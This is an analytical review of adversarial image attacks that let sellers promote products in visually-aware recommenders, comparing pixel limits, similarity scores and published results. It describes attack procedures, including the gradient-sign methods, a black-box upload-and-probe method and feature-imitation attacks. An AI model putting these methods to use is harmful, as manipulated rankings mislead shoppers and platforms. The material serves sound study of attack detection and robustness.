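# Visible and Statistical Stealth of Adversarial Images in Recommendation: Pixel Limits, Epsilon 32 and Generated Images

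## How a change to a product image is measured and who might notice it

A recommender system is a program that predicts which items each user will want and ranks them accordingly. Most recommenders learn from behaviour such as purchases, clicks and reviews. A visually-aware recommender also uses features that it computes from the item photos. Sellers often supply these photos, and a seller can alter one to make the recommender rank the product higher. The altered photo is called an adversarial image, which is an image changed on purpose so that a model responds wrongly or as the attacker wishes. The product that the seller wants to move up the list is called the target item.

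An altered product image is of little use to an attacker if somebody notices it and removes the listing. Papers on these attacks therefore tend to claim that their images are hard to spot, citing a limit on pixel changes, a similarity score or a statistical distance. These quantities measure different things, and none directly records what a shopper sees.

### From photo to ranking score

A frequent target of these attacks is a model called VBPR, short for Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking. He and McAuley (2015), in *VBPR*, started from matrix factorization, a method that describes every user and every item by a short list of numbers and learns those numbers from past behaviour. The method has little to go on when an item is new and nobody has bought it yet, which is known as the cold start problem. He and McAuley added two terms that depend on the photo. The full score of item i for user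 u is

score(u, i) = α + βᵤ + βᵢ + γᵤ·γᵢ + θᵤ·(E fᵢ) + β′·fᵢ

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. α is a constant, βᵤ and βᵢ are general tendencies of the user and the item, and γᵤ·γᵢ is the match between user and item that the model has learned from behaviour. fᵢ represents the photo as a list of 4,096 numbers, which He and McAuley took from a late layer of an image network already trained to classify 1.2 million photographs. E is a table of learned weights that condenses these numbers to about 20 visual dimensions. θᵤ is the user's taste in each dimension, and β′ captures what users in general think of an item's looks.

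For any one user, α and βᵤ are the same for every item and have no effect on the order. A merchant who replaces the photo changes only fᵢ. If f′ᵢ stands for the features of the new photo, the score moves by

θᵤ·E(f′ᵢ − fᵢ) + β′·(f′ᵢ − fᵢ)

and everything else in the formula stays where it was, at least until the platform retrains the model. The attacker's task is to find a change in the pixels that moves the features in a direction which many users' tastes reward. One way to do this is to imitate the features of a popular product, the reference item.

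The image terms matter most for items with few recorded interactions. He and McAuley measured ranking quality by AUC, the chance that the model ranks an item the user chose above one the user did not choose, where guessing scores 0.5. On data from Tradesy.com, a marketplace for second-hand clothes, the version without images scored 0.5241 on items with fewer than five recorded interactions, and VBPR scored 0.7594. For mobile phones and accessories, the gain on such items was smaller, from 0.5346 to 0.6056. *Visually-Aware Fashion Recommendation and Design with Generative Image Models* (Kang, Fang and colleagues, 2017) describes a later model, DVBPR, which trains the image network together with the recommender. It reduces the score to θᵤ·Φ(Xᵢ), where Φ(Xᵢ) is the network's output for photo Xᵢ, so the photo is the only information about the item that affects its score.

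Small changes in pixels can shift such a score very far. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n input values by a small amount ε, always in the direction that raises the total, and the weights have an average size of m, the total grows by ε × m × n. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of DVBPR, has 150,528 colour values, so the total can change a lot even when each value changes very little. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

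Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, described two ways that a small change in pixels may affect a VBPR score. It may change the image's features a lot, or it may change them only slightly but in a way that the score reacts to strongly. In their example with one user and four images, VBPR at first ranked the image that the user had interacted with above the other three, but it no longer did after small perturbations of the images.

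Merchants are well placed to manipulate product images. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, note that sellers on many platforms write their own item descriptions and choose their own images, and that a higher position brings them buyers. Forbidding sellers to change photos once an item has interactions would still leave new items open to manipulation, because the recommender relies on the merchant's photo when an item has no interactions. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*, add that a catalogue can hold more than a million items, with images that mostly come from outside parties.

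### Norms, epsilon and the lowest possible PSNR

An ordinary digital photo stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. The perturbation is the set of differences between these numbers in the altered image and in the original. To limit its size, an attacker or researcher has to combine thousands of differences into one number, and there are several ways to do this.

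Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three common measures of how much an image has changed. The L0 distance counts how many pixels have changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single difference in pixel value.

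These norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. If every colour value in the 224 by 224 pixel photo moves by one level, the L-infinity norm is 1 and the L2 norm is about 388, the square root of 150,528. If only one colour value in one pixel changes, from 0 to 255, both norms are 255. The single-pixel change is therefore smaller by L2 but 255 times larger by L-infinity.

Epsilon is the largest change that the attacker allows to any colour value, which makes it a limit on the L-infinity norm of the change. Many papers rescale colour values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so an epsilon of 32 becomes 32/255, or about 0.125. Each epsilon therefore needs to be reported with its scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used an epsilon of .007 in a demonstration and noted that it matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image after their network had converted the values to real numbers.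 On a plain scale of 0 to 1, the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004, so .007 would be nearly two steps. Tang and colleagues also use 0.007 in their example and remark that people can hardly perceive the change.

A limit on epsilon also fixes how bad one widely used similarity score can get. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared differences over all colour values, and converts it to decibels:

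PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means the two images are closer. For a given epsilon, PSNR is lowest when the perturbation moves every value by the full epsilon. The MSE is then ε², and the formula becomes 20 × log₁₀(255/ε).

| Epsilon (scale 0 to 255) | Epsilon (scale 0 to 1) | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.016 | about 36 dB |
| 8 | 0.031 | about 30 dB |
| 16 | 0.063 | about 24 dB |
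| 32 | 0.125 | about 18 dB |

Each doubling of epsilon lowers the floor by about 6 dB. A real attack reaches the floor only if no value is clipped at the end of its range. Liu and Larson, for instance, clip the altered image to the valid range and round it so that an 8-bit file can hold it. Many product photos have a white background, where the colour values are already 255 and cannot rise. If this leaves half of all values unchanged, the MSE halves, and the PSNR at an epsilon of 32 is about 21 dB instead of 18.

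Epsilon limits how far an attack can change each colour value, but attacks with the same epsilon can differ in how much of that allowance they use, where in the photo they use it, and in what pattern. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses nearly all of it. The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each colour value helps, then moves the value by the full epsilon in that direction. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes an iterative version that takes many small steps and clips the result back to within epsilon after each one. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps for an epsilon of 4 and 36 for 32. That is enough for the image to reach the limit, but individual values may reverse direction along the way, and an attack with fewer steps may stop well short of the limit.

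Two attacks that use the whole allowance can still look different, depending on the pattern of the change. Adding 32 to every colour value of a mid-grey photo only makes it somewhat brighter, while adding 32 to a random half of the pixels and subtracting 32 from the rest makes it grainy. Both changes have an L-infinity norm of 32, the same L2 norm and a PSNR of 18 dB, so a reader cannot tell from an epsilon of 32 alone which kind of picture an attack produced.

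### Three checks on an altered photo

The most obvious check is to have people look at the image. What they notice depends partly on how much time they have and whether they have any motive to search for differences, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. A shopper scrolling through a list of shoes has little of either and no original to compare with, so a change is much harder to notice than it is for a participant in an experiment who can flip between two versions of one photo. A claim that a change is invisible therefore means little without the conditions under which people failed to see it.

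A paired similarity score compares the altered photo with its own original. Examples are PSNR, SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS, which compares features from a neural network. A researcher who made the attack has the original that these scores need, but a platform normally doesn't, unless it has kept an older picture of the same listing or can get one from the manufacturer. The scores also match human perception imperfectly. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which people would find subtle but which is large by any of the norms for most images. Carlini and Wagner, who rely on such distances throughout, also write that none of them perfectly measures similarity as people perceive it.

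A distribution-level test does not need the original image. It checks whether an image, or a set of images, fits the statistics of ordinary images. Some of these tests work on a single file, while others need a whole collection, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the distance between two sets of images. The difference matters in practice because Liu and Larson assume that the attacker alters one item at a time, and a platform that suspects one listing has a single photo to examine.

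A photo can pass one of these checks and fail another. If a change alters only the lowest bit of each colour value, no value moves by more than one level and the PSNR cannot fall below 48 dB. Carlini and Wagner made an image classifier mislabel photographs with changes of this size, which they called "impossible to detect visually". Such a picture would pass both inspection by a person and a check with a paired score.

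A statistical test may still detect a change that a viewer would miss. The evidence comes from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in ordinary files. A simple way to hide a message is to overwrite the lowest bits of an image with it. This can turn a value of 120 into 121, or 121 into 120, but never 121 into 122, so the values form closed pairs. *Securing LSB embedding against structural steganalysis* (2020) describes how this evens out the counts within each pair. If a photo contains 900 values of 120 and 500 of 121, then overwriting all the lowest bits with random ones leaves about 700 of each. There is no reason to expect this in pair after pair of a natural photo. *Steganalysis* (2014) describes a chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, using the mean of each pair's two counts as the expected count. The test needs only the suspect file. *LSB Matching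 Steganalysis Based on Patterns of Pixel Differences and Random Embedding* (2017) reports that a related method can detect hidden messages even at an embedding rate of 0.03.

It is less certain how far this applies to adversarial images. An attacker picks the changes to suit a model, and they do not form a random message, so the evening-out may be weak or absent. Changes of plus or minus one that cross the borders between pairs are more like a variant called LSB matching, which leaves a different trace by slightly lowering the peaks of the histogram of pixel values and filling in its dips. A change of one level can therefore leave a statistical trace, depending on how the attacker makes it.

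An image can change a great deal by pixel measures and still look normal to shoppers. Suppose a merchant recolours a brown shoe red in a photo where the shoe fills 30% of the frame, and each of the shoe's colour values changes by 100 levels. The PSNR is about 13 dB, lower than any perturbation with an epsilon of 32 could produce, and anybody who saw the two versions side by side would notice the difference at once. But the altered version looks like an ordinary photo of a red shoe, so a shopper who has never seen the original has no reason to suspect it. A distribution-level test is also unlikely to detect the change if the editing is clean and red shoes are common in the catalogue. A customer who buys the shoe will notice only when a brown one arrives.

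### Imperceptible and unsuspicious

The recoloured shoe shows the difference between "imperceptible" and "unsuspicious". A change is imperceptible if people cannot detect it under stated viewing conditions. An image is unsuspicious if people may well see the change but do not take it for manipulation. The red shoe is unsuspicious, though its new colour is easy to see. Visible grain can also be unsuspicious if the shopper attributes it to a cheap camera or heavy compression.

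Gilmer and colleagues drew a similar distinction, based on what an attacker has to achieve. For an indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker must start from an image they did not choose and make a change that no human can detect. A content-preserving perturbation can be any size as long as the picture still shows the same thing. A non-suspicious input only has to look real to a person, and it may have no original. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would strictly need an indistinguishable perturbation and found no compelling example. They acknowledged that a less noticeable attack may last longer or be easier to deny.

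A merchant's position fits the looser descriptions better. The merchant takes or chooses the photo, and nobody else need ever see an earlier version. The picture has to show the product and look like a product photo. In an attack that Liu and Larson tested, the merchant uses this freedom to visibly paste a popular product into the target item's photo, with a caption such as "match your jeans", so that the result passes for ordinary marketing.

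Researchers disagree about how visible an attacker's changes to a product image can realistically be. Liu and Larson consider strong perturbations realistic because large platforms cannot vet every image by hand, though they concede that shoppers may avoid a product whose photo looks poor. Chen and colleagues object that this attack distorts images so much that users would easily detect them, and they require an altered photo to resemble its original closely. Part of the dispute is about which standard applies. Close resemblance to the original matters if someone can compare the two photos, but a shopper who sees only the uploaded one can judge only whether it looks wrong by itself.

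The distinction also affects what an experiment with viewers can establish. Asking people which of two versions was altered tests whether the change is imperceptible. To test whether the altered photo is unsuspicious, the experimenter would have to show it among other listings, without the original, and see whether anyone remarks on it. People who cannot tell the two versions apart would presumably find nothing odd in the altered photo on its own, but people who can might still scroll past it without suspecting anything.

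## Early attacks on recommendation images and their similarity scores

Between 2018 and 2021, three groups of researchers showed that small changes to item images can disrupt a visually-aware recommender. All three described the changes as slight or invisible to people, but the largest change they allowed to a colour value ranged from about 2 levels out of 255 in one paper to 20 in another. The papers also offered different kinds of evidence that people would not notice the changes.

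### AMR: a small demonstration and a training method

Tang and colleagues wanted to make recommenders more robust and needed an attack mainly to train against. Their attacker knows the whole model and tries to make its recommendations less accurate rather than to promote a product. They altered pixels only in an example with one user and four Pinterest images, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with an epsilon of 0.007. They did not state the scale of epsilon.

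If the colour values ran from 0 to 1, the limit is about 1.8 levels, and the PSNR cannot fall below about 43 dB. If they ran from −1 to 1, as some networks expect, the limit is half that. If they ran from 0 to 255, saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the change. The remark that people can hardly perceive the change is believable in all three cases, but only the printed pictures support it. Tang and colleagues give no similarity score and report no test with viewers.

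Their training method, Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR), perturbs image features instead of pixels. Perturbing pixels would have meant retraining the image network along with the recommender, which is slow and likely to overfit when there are so few recorded interactions. During training, AMR computes a perturbed score:

score(u, i) = pᵤ·(qᵢ + E(cᵢ + Δᵢ))

Here pᵤ and qᵢ are the learned descriptions of the user and the item, cᵢ holds the image features, and E condenses those features as in VBPR. Δᵢ is the perturbation, whose L2 norm is at most epsilon. Each training example consists of a user, an item the user chose and one they did not. The program finds the perturbations that would most damage the order of the two items, then adjusts the model to rank the items correctly both with and without them.

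This made the recommender more robust. Tang and colleagues measured ranking quality by NDCG@10, which is higher the nearer the right item is to the top of a list of ten. With an epsilon of 0.1 on Amazon data, NDCG@10 fell by 30.4% for VBPR and by 5.3% for AMR. With an epsilon of 0.2, it fell by 67.7% and 20.2%.

These epsilons cannot be converted into grey levels because they limit the length of a change in the list of features, and there may be no photo whose features equal cᵢ + Δᵢ. A loss of 67.7% therefore does not show how visibly a photo would have to change to cause it.

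### TAaMR: changing the class of an image

Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020), in *TAaMR*, gave the attacker a commercial aim. The attacker alters photos from a category that the recommender seldom shows, such as socks, until an image classifier classifies them as a more popular category, such as running shoes. Di Noia and colleagues tried this against VBPR and AMR on two fashion datasets, using FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative version of FGSM that starts from random noise. Recohut's *TAaMR*, a set of notes on the paper, includes a before-and-after example with an epsilon of 8.

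According to the abstract, the attacks changed the recommendation lists while "keeping the original human judgment on the perturbed images". This could mean that people see no difference, or only that they still recognise a sock as a sock, though the image may look grainy.

TAaMR tries to change the ranking indirectly, by changing how a classifier labels a photo. The attacker looks for an altered photo x* within distance epsilon of the original such that F(x*) = t, where F is the classifier and t is the popular class. This condition doesn't include the users' tastes or the ranking score, so the attacker relies on the recommender to score the item higher for whatever features the photo gains as it is altered to fit the new class.

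Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues tested how reliable this is in *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (2020). They assumed an attacker who knows the image network completely, sees all recommendation lists and can replace photos on the platform's own servers. They altered the photos of a whole category using FGSM and PGD with an epsilon of 4 or 8, then retrained the recommender on the altered photos. They also tried Carlini and Wagner's attack, which keeps the L2 norm of the changes small. They saved the photos in a lossless format because JPEG compression can weaken such attacks.

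The table shows results for VBPR on an Amazon men's fashion dataset, where the attacker wanted the classifier to mistake sandals for running shoes. Feature loss is the mean squared difference between the image features before and after the attack. The last column is a hit ratio for the whole category. Its formula divides by the list length, but the published values grow with that length and can exceed 1, so they appear to be the average number of sandals in a user's top 20.

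| Attack | Success against the classifier | Feature loss (thousandths) | Sandals in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.64 |
| FGSM, epsilon 4 | 65% | 14.1 | 0.57 |
| FGSM, epsilon 8 | 87% | 36.3 | 0.61 |
| PGD, epsilon 4 | 97% | 36.9 | 1.09 |
| PGD, epsilon 8 | 100% | 135.0 | 1.57 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 89% | 20.5 | 0.60 |

FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack fooled the classifier on most photos, yet sandals appeared slightly less often. PGD with an epsilon of 8 more than doubled their number. Anelli and colleagues conclude that success against the classifier does not explain the effect on recommendations, and that the size of the feature change is a better guide. It is still an incomplete guide, because FGSM with an epsilon of 8 and PGD with an epsilon of 4 changed the features by almost the same amount, but only PGD moved the sandals up. This is probably because feature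 loss measures how far the features moved, not whether they moved toward what users like.

Feature loss measures the network's response to the altered pixels, so it doesn't measure visibility either. An attacker wants a small change in pixels to produce a large response. At an epsilon of 8, FGSM and PGD have the same pixel limit, but the feature loss for PGD is nearly four times as large.

AMR offered little protection, although it was trained on perturbed features. The strongest PGD attack raised the number of sandals in its lists from 0.39 to 2.13, a bigger rise than for VBPR.

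*Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) later measured the prediction shift, the change in the recommender's predicted score. On Amazon men's fashion, TAaMR produced average shifts of 2.6 to 10.6 with FGSM and 3.1 to 11.7 with PGD. FGSM looks much stronger here than in the table above, possibly because an item's score can rise considerably without the item reaching anyone's top 20. Liu and Larson later compared TAaMR with attacks that target the ranking itself.

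### An attack without access to the recommender

In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) tried to push a single product into the top of chosen users' lists, ignoring image classes. In the simplest version, the attacker can read all the recommender's parameters and takes small FGSM steps that raise the product's score.

In the more realistic black-box versions, the attacker cannot look inside the recommender but knows which public image network it uses to compute features. This allows the attacker to split the problem in two. The effect of the pixels on the features follows from the public network. To estimate the effect of the features on the score, the attacker

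- makes several slightly different copies of the photo and computes the features of each,
- uploads the copies one after another and notes the score that the product receives each time,
- solves a system of linear equations for the effect of each feature on the score.

If the platform shows only a ranking, the attacker treats rank r among N items as a score of 1 − r/N. The attacker opens an account with the same purchase history as a particular user to see the scores or ranks that user would get.

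Cohen and colleagues tested this attack on 100 random pairs of users and products, with VBPR as one of the recommenders. On Amazon clothing data, the product was in the user's top 20 in close to zero cases before the attack. Afterward it reached the top 20 in 91% of cases when the attacker knew the whole model, 58% when the attacker saw scores, 53% when the attacker saw the full ranking, and 23% when the attacker saw only the top 1% of the ranking. The attack also worked on electronics, where images improved the recommender's AUC by only 2%. There the product reached the top 20 in 60% of cases with full knowledge of the model and in 27% with scores or the full ranking. Oddly, the figure was 50% when the attacker saw only the top 1%.

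Replacing a product's photo with that of the most popular item in its category raised products by thousands of places on average, but almost none reached the top 20. Blending a faint copy of the popular photo into the original was no more successful.

The black-box attack needs many uploads. With 32 copies per step and 20 steps, the attacker replaces one product's photo 640 times, which a platform could notice from its logs without looking at the images. Using fewer copies per step reduces the number of uploads, but the attack then takes more steps, and each step adds noise to the photo. When the attacker sees the full ranking, reaching a hit rate of about 0.5 takes 8 steps and 512 uploads with 64 copies per step, or 15 steps and 240 uploads with 16 copies per step.

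Cohen and colleagues allow at most 20 steps, each of which changes a colour value by at most one level. A value can therefore change by up to 20 levels, two and a half times the larger epsilon used by Anelli and colleagues, and the PSNR can fall to about 22 dB. Cohen and colleagues still call the perturbations "human-imperceptible", citing a similarity score and their own inspection of the images.

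### SSIM and the white background

The score they used is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced in 2004. It compares two images x and y in small windows, commonly 11 by 11 pixels. For each window, one computes the mean brightness μ of both versions, their variances σ², which measure how much the pixel values spread around the mean, and their covariance σₓᵧ, which measures how far the two versions vary together. The score of the window is

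SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

The left factor compares brightness, and the right factor compares contrast and pattern. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows.

Cohen and colleagues report an average SSIM of 0.965 after 10 steps, 0.942 after 20 and 0.914 after 30. They set the limit at 20 steps because they saw noticeable degradation beyond that, mainly an unnatural texture in the solid white backgrounds of most photos. The limit therefore rests on their own inspection of the images, since the scores alone don't establish that 0.942 is acceptable and 0.914 is too low. They do not report asking other people to judge the images.

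Images with the same SSIM can contain very different amounts of noise. On a flat background the original has no variance, and the right-hand factor becomes C₂ / (σᵧ² + C₂). Noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels then gives a score of about 0.94. On a coarse fabric with a variance of 2,000, the noise must reach a standard deviation of 16 levels to lower the score to 0.94. It is reasonable for the score to allow more noise on texture, because texture also hides noise from people. But the formula cannot show whether people find the noise equally hard to see in both cases.

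Averaging over windows can also hide a visible flaw. If nine tenths of the windows are untouched and the rest score 0.42, the image has an SSIM of 0.942, the same as the average that Cohen and colleagues accept. On a flat background, a score of 0.42 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 9 levels, and a viewer could well notice a patch of it on plain white.

Another weakness of SSIM is that it penalises the same darkening less in bright areas than in dark ones. Cohen and colleagues write the opposite, that SSIM accounts for distortions being more visible in bright areas. If a nearly white background darkens from 250 to 240, the brightness factor is 0.999. If a dark shoe darkens from 50 to 40, it is 0.976.

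### LPIPS and what the scores were fitted to

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how much two images differ in their neural network features. Each image produces a list of responses at every position in several of the network's layers. LPIPS rescales each list to length 1, subtracts one image's list from the other's, and multiplies each difference by a learned weight. It then squares the weighted differences and adds them up at each position, averages these sums within each layer, and adds the layer averages together. Identical images score 0, and a higher score means that the images are less alike.

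The group behind TAaMR soon turned to scores of this kind. In *Assessing perceptual and recommendation mutation of adversarially-poisoned visual recommenders*, Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020) examined 24 combinations of attacks, defences and recommenders. They estimated the effect on users with "offline-visual metrics", which are computed from the images without a viewer, but they concluded that human evaluation is important for identifying these attacks. Merra's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021), reports LPIPS for attacked Amazon images alongside success rate and feature loss.

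SSIM and LPIPS have some basis in human judgments, but those judgments don't show whether people would notice that an image had been altered. Wang and colleagues checked SSIM against people's quality ratings of photographs compressed with JPEG and JPEG2000, and viewers may notice a fault and still rate a picture as good. The weights in LPIPS come from experiments in which people saw an original patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original. That choice shows which distortion looks milder, but both may be easy to see.

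A threshold taken from such experiments may not carry over to product photos. Texture helps to hide noise, and it fills much of the frame in ordinary photographs, but product photos often have a large area of plain white. The distortions differ too. JPEG compression loses the most detail in busy areas and leaves solid white almost clean, whereas an attack that follows the sign of a gradient also changes pixels in the background. A compressed street scene that looks fine and an attacked photo of a shoe with a visibly dirty background could therefore both have an SSIM of 0.94.

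LPIPS can also be misleading for adversarial images, because the attacker chooses the perturbation for its effect on a neural network. If the network inside LPIPS reacts to the same patterns as the recommender's, the score may be high even when people see no difference. An attacker who knows that a platform checks LPIPS can also optimise for a change that keeps the score low, whether or not people would notice it. Setting a threshold for product photos would require showing people altered photos and recording when they begin to notice the change.

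## The 2021 item promotion attack with a pixel limit of 32

Cohen and colleagues stopped at a change of 20 levels because the photos looked worse beyond that. Liu and Larson posted their paper in June 2020 and published it in 2021. They set a default epsilon of 32 and accepted that people may notice the change. They argued that a merchant can get away with a visible change, and that an attack often works without one. Their method, Adversarial Item Promotion (AIP), consists of three attacks that differ in how much the merchant knows about the recommender.

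### One new item in every user's list

Liu and Larson used two fashion datasets: men's clothing from Amazon, with 34,244 users and 110,636 items, and Tradesy.com, with 33,864 users and 326,393 items. From each, they randomly picked 1,000 cold items, which no user had interacted with, and kept them out of the training data.

The experiment imitates a recommender with two stages:

- A model that knows only past behaviour picks 1,000 candidate items for each user.
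- The researchers add an item that the user really chose, which they had held back from training, and one cold item with either its original or its altered photo.
- A visually-aware recommender ranks all 1,002 items.

The main measure is HR@5, the share of users who get the cold item in their top five, averaged over the cold items. Ranking items at random would give 5/1,002, or about 0.005. With their original photos, the cold items on Amazon scored 0.0010 to 0.0017, or 34 to 58 users. The held-back items scored about 0.019.

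These figures assume that the platform includes the cold item in every user's candidate set. If the platform included it for only a tenth of users, about a tenth as many users would see it in their top five.

Liu and Larson attacked the recommenders VBPR, DVBPR and AlexRank, a simple baseline. AlexRank takes features from AlexNet, a public image network, and computes the average squared distance between the cold item's features and those of each item in the user's history. It ranks the item higher when this distance is smaller.

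### Three merchants with different knowledge

The insider attack (INSA) assumes somebody who works at the platform and can read the learned tastes of all users. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ of the photo X that raises the item's score across the whole user base. For two of the recommenders, the quantity to maximise is

VBPR: Σᵤ θᵤ·E f(X + δ)

DVBPR: Σᵤ exp(θᵤ·Φ(X + δ))

For AlexRank, the attacker minimises the average distance to the items in users' histories.

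The VBPR formula adds up every user's score. Since θᵤ enters it linearly, the attacker needs only the sum of all the taste lists and pushes the photo's features in that direction. The exponential in the DVBPR formula gives more weight to users who already score the item highly. Raising a score from 5 to 6 adds about 148 times as much to the total as raising one from 0 to 1, so the attack favours users for whom the item is already close to the top five.

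Liu and Larson do not consider this attacker particularly realistic and include INSA to show the most damage an attack could do. INSA takes little compute once the attacker has access. One graphics card produced 1,000 altered images in about two hours.

The expert attack (EXPA) needs no information about users. The merchant picks a reference item that sells well, which anyone can find from advertising or sales trends, and changes the photo until its features resemble those of the reference item:

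minimise ‖Φ(X + δ) − Φ(X_ref)‖

Here Φ is the image network, and the bars stand for Euclidean length. The reference items were Levi's 501 jeans on Amazon and a grey coat on Tradesy, the most popular products in the training data.

EXPA requires access to the recommender's image network. Liu and Larson call this realistic because many recommenders use networks that anyone can download. That is true of AlexRank and VBPR, but DVBPR's network is trained on the platform's own data, so a merchant would have to obtain that network or a close substitute. EXPA's results against DVBPR therefore assume more access than its description suggests.

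The semantic attack (SEMA) requires only a popular product and an image editor. In the version that Liu and Larson tested, a program shrinks a photo of the popular product (jeans or a coat), pastes it beside the target item and adds a caption inviting the shopper to match the two. They also made an example of a more natural version, in which a model wears both products. They did not test this version because staging 1,000 such photos would have taken too long, but they point out that a real merchant needs only one.

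### Results at the full limit

The table gives HR@5 for all 1,000 cold items, with an epsilon of 32 for INSA and EXPA. SEMA has no pixel limit.

| Photo | Amazon, AlexRank | Amazon, VBPR | Amazon, DVBPR | Tradesy, AlexRank | Tradesy, VBPR | Tradesy, DVBPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 |
| INSA | 0.8296 | 0.2678 | 0.7211 | 0.9399 | 0.0783 | 0.2711 |
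| EXPA | 0.0036 | 0.0150 | 0.0646 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 | 0.0384 |
| SEMA | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.0181 | 0.0000 | 0.0048 | 0.0005 |

The insider attack, INSA, can put almost any product in front of most users of AlexRank, and of DVBPR on Amazon. EXPA is far weaker. Its best hit rate, 0.0646, corresponds to about 2,200 Amazon users, compared with about 24,700 for INSA on the same recommender. EXPA's best rate is still more than three times the rate for items that users actually chose. Against AlexRank on Amazon, EXPA triples the hit rate but leaves it below what a random order would give. Chen and colleagues later described the effect of earlier image attacks as inconsistent, and absent in some datasets.

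The choice of reference item explains part of the difference between the datasets. The grey coat seldom reached a top five on Tradesy, so a product that imitated it could not rise far. Even an EXPA attacker who copies the reference item's features perfectly can expect at most roughly that item's rank.

One INSA result doesn't fit the printed method. Against VBPR on Tradesy, the hit rate rose from 0.0022 to 0.0783, but the average score over all users fell by 0.79. The VBPR formula for INSA maximises the sum of these scores, so a successful attack should have raised the average. Liu and Larson remark correctly that a merchant benefits from rank and not from score, but this doesn't explain the fall. An exponential formula like the one for DVBPR could produce this pattern by raising the score for a minority of users and lowering it for the rest.

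Liu and Larson also compared their attacks with TAaMR, which makes a classifier mistake the item for one of a more popular class, in this case T-shirts on Amazon and suits on Tradesy. TAaMR never raised HR@5 by more than 0.0183, far less than INSA, whose smallest gain was 0.0761. TAaMR sometimes beat EXPA. Its best gain against VBPR on Tradesy was 0.0183, compared with 0.0026 for EXPA, and its best against AlexRank on Amazon was 0.0100, compared with 0.0025. But EXPA did much better against DVBPR, where TAaMR had little effect. Liu and Larson attribute this to the difference between AlexNet, which they used to run TAaMR, and the network inside DVBPR. If so, a merchant who can only guess at DVBPR's network may do much worse with EXPA too.

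### Results with smaller limits

Liu and Larson write that success "is not dependent on a highly noticeable change to the image appearance". To test this, they repeated INSA and EXPA with smaller epsilons on 100 of the cold items. These are the HR@5 values for Amazon:

| Recommender and attack | Original photo | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 16 | Epsilon 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexRank, INSA | 0.0023 | 0.7856 | 0.8180 | 0.8258 | 0.8297 |
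| AlexRank, EXPA | 0.0023 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| VBPR, INSA | 0.0018 | 0.2932 | 0.3159 | 0.3498 | 0.3599 |
| VBPR, EXPA | 0.0018 | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0135 | 0.0167 |
| DVBPR, INSA | 0.0007 | 0.0049 | 0.0391 | 0.3706 | 0.7039 |
| DVBPR, EXPA | 0.0007 | 0.0021 | 0.0088 | 0.0313 | 0.0554 |

The claim holds for an insider who attacks AlexRank or VBPR. With an epsilon of 4, INSA already reaches 95% of its full hit rate on AlexRank and 81% on VBPR. At that limit the PSNR cannot fall below about 36 dB, and a merchant would have little reason to degrade the photo further.

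Liu and Larson acknowledge that DVBPR is more sensitive to epsilon than the other two recommenders. INSA's hit rate is 0.0049 at an epsilon of 4, about what a random order would give, and it nearly doubles between 16 and 32. On Tradesy, INSA with an epsilon of 4 gave items a slightly lower hit rate than their original photos did, at 0.0015 compared with 0.0018.

For the more realistic EXPA attacker, the claim is weaker. Against VBPR, an epsilon of 4 more than halves the hit rate, from 0.0018 to 0.0008. Perhaps a shoe whose features move slightly toward those of the jeans loses some users who liked its look before it gains any who like the jeans. Against DVBPR, an epsilon of 4 triples the hit rate, but the rate starts so low that the product gains only about 48 users, compared with almost 1,900 at an epsilon of 32. Against AlexRank, the result is the same at every epsilon, possibly because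 a change of 4 levels is enough to copy the features of the jeans and the jeans don't rank highly there.

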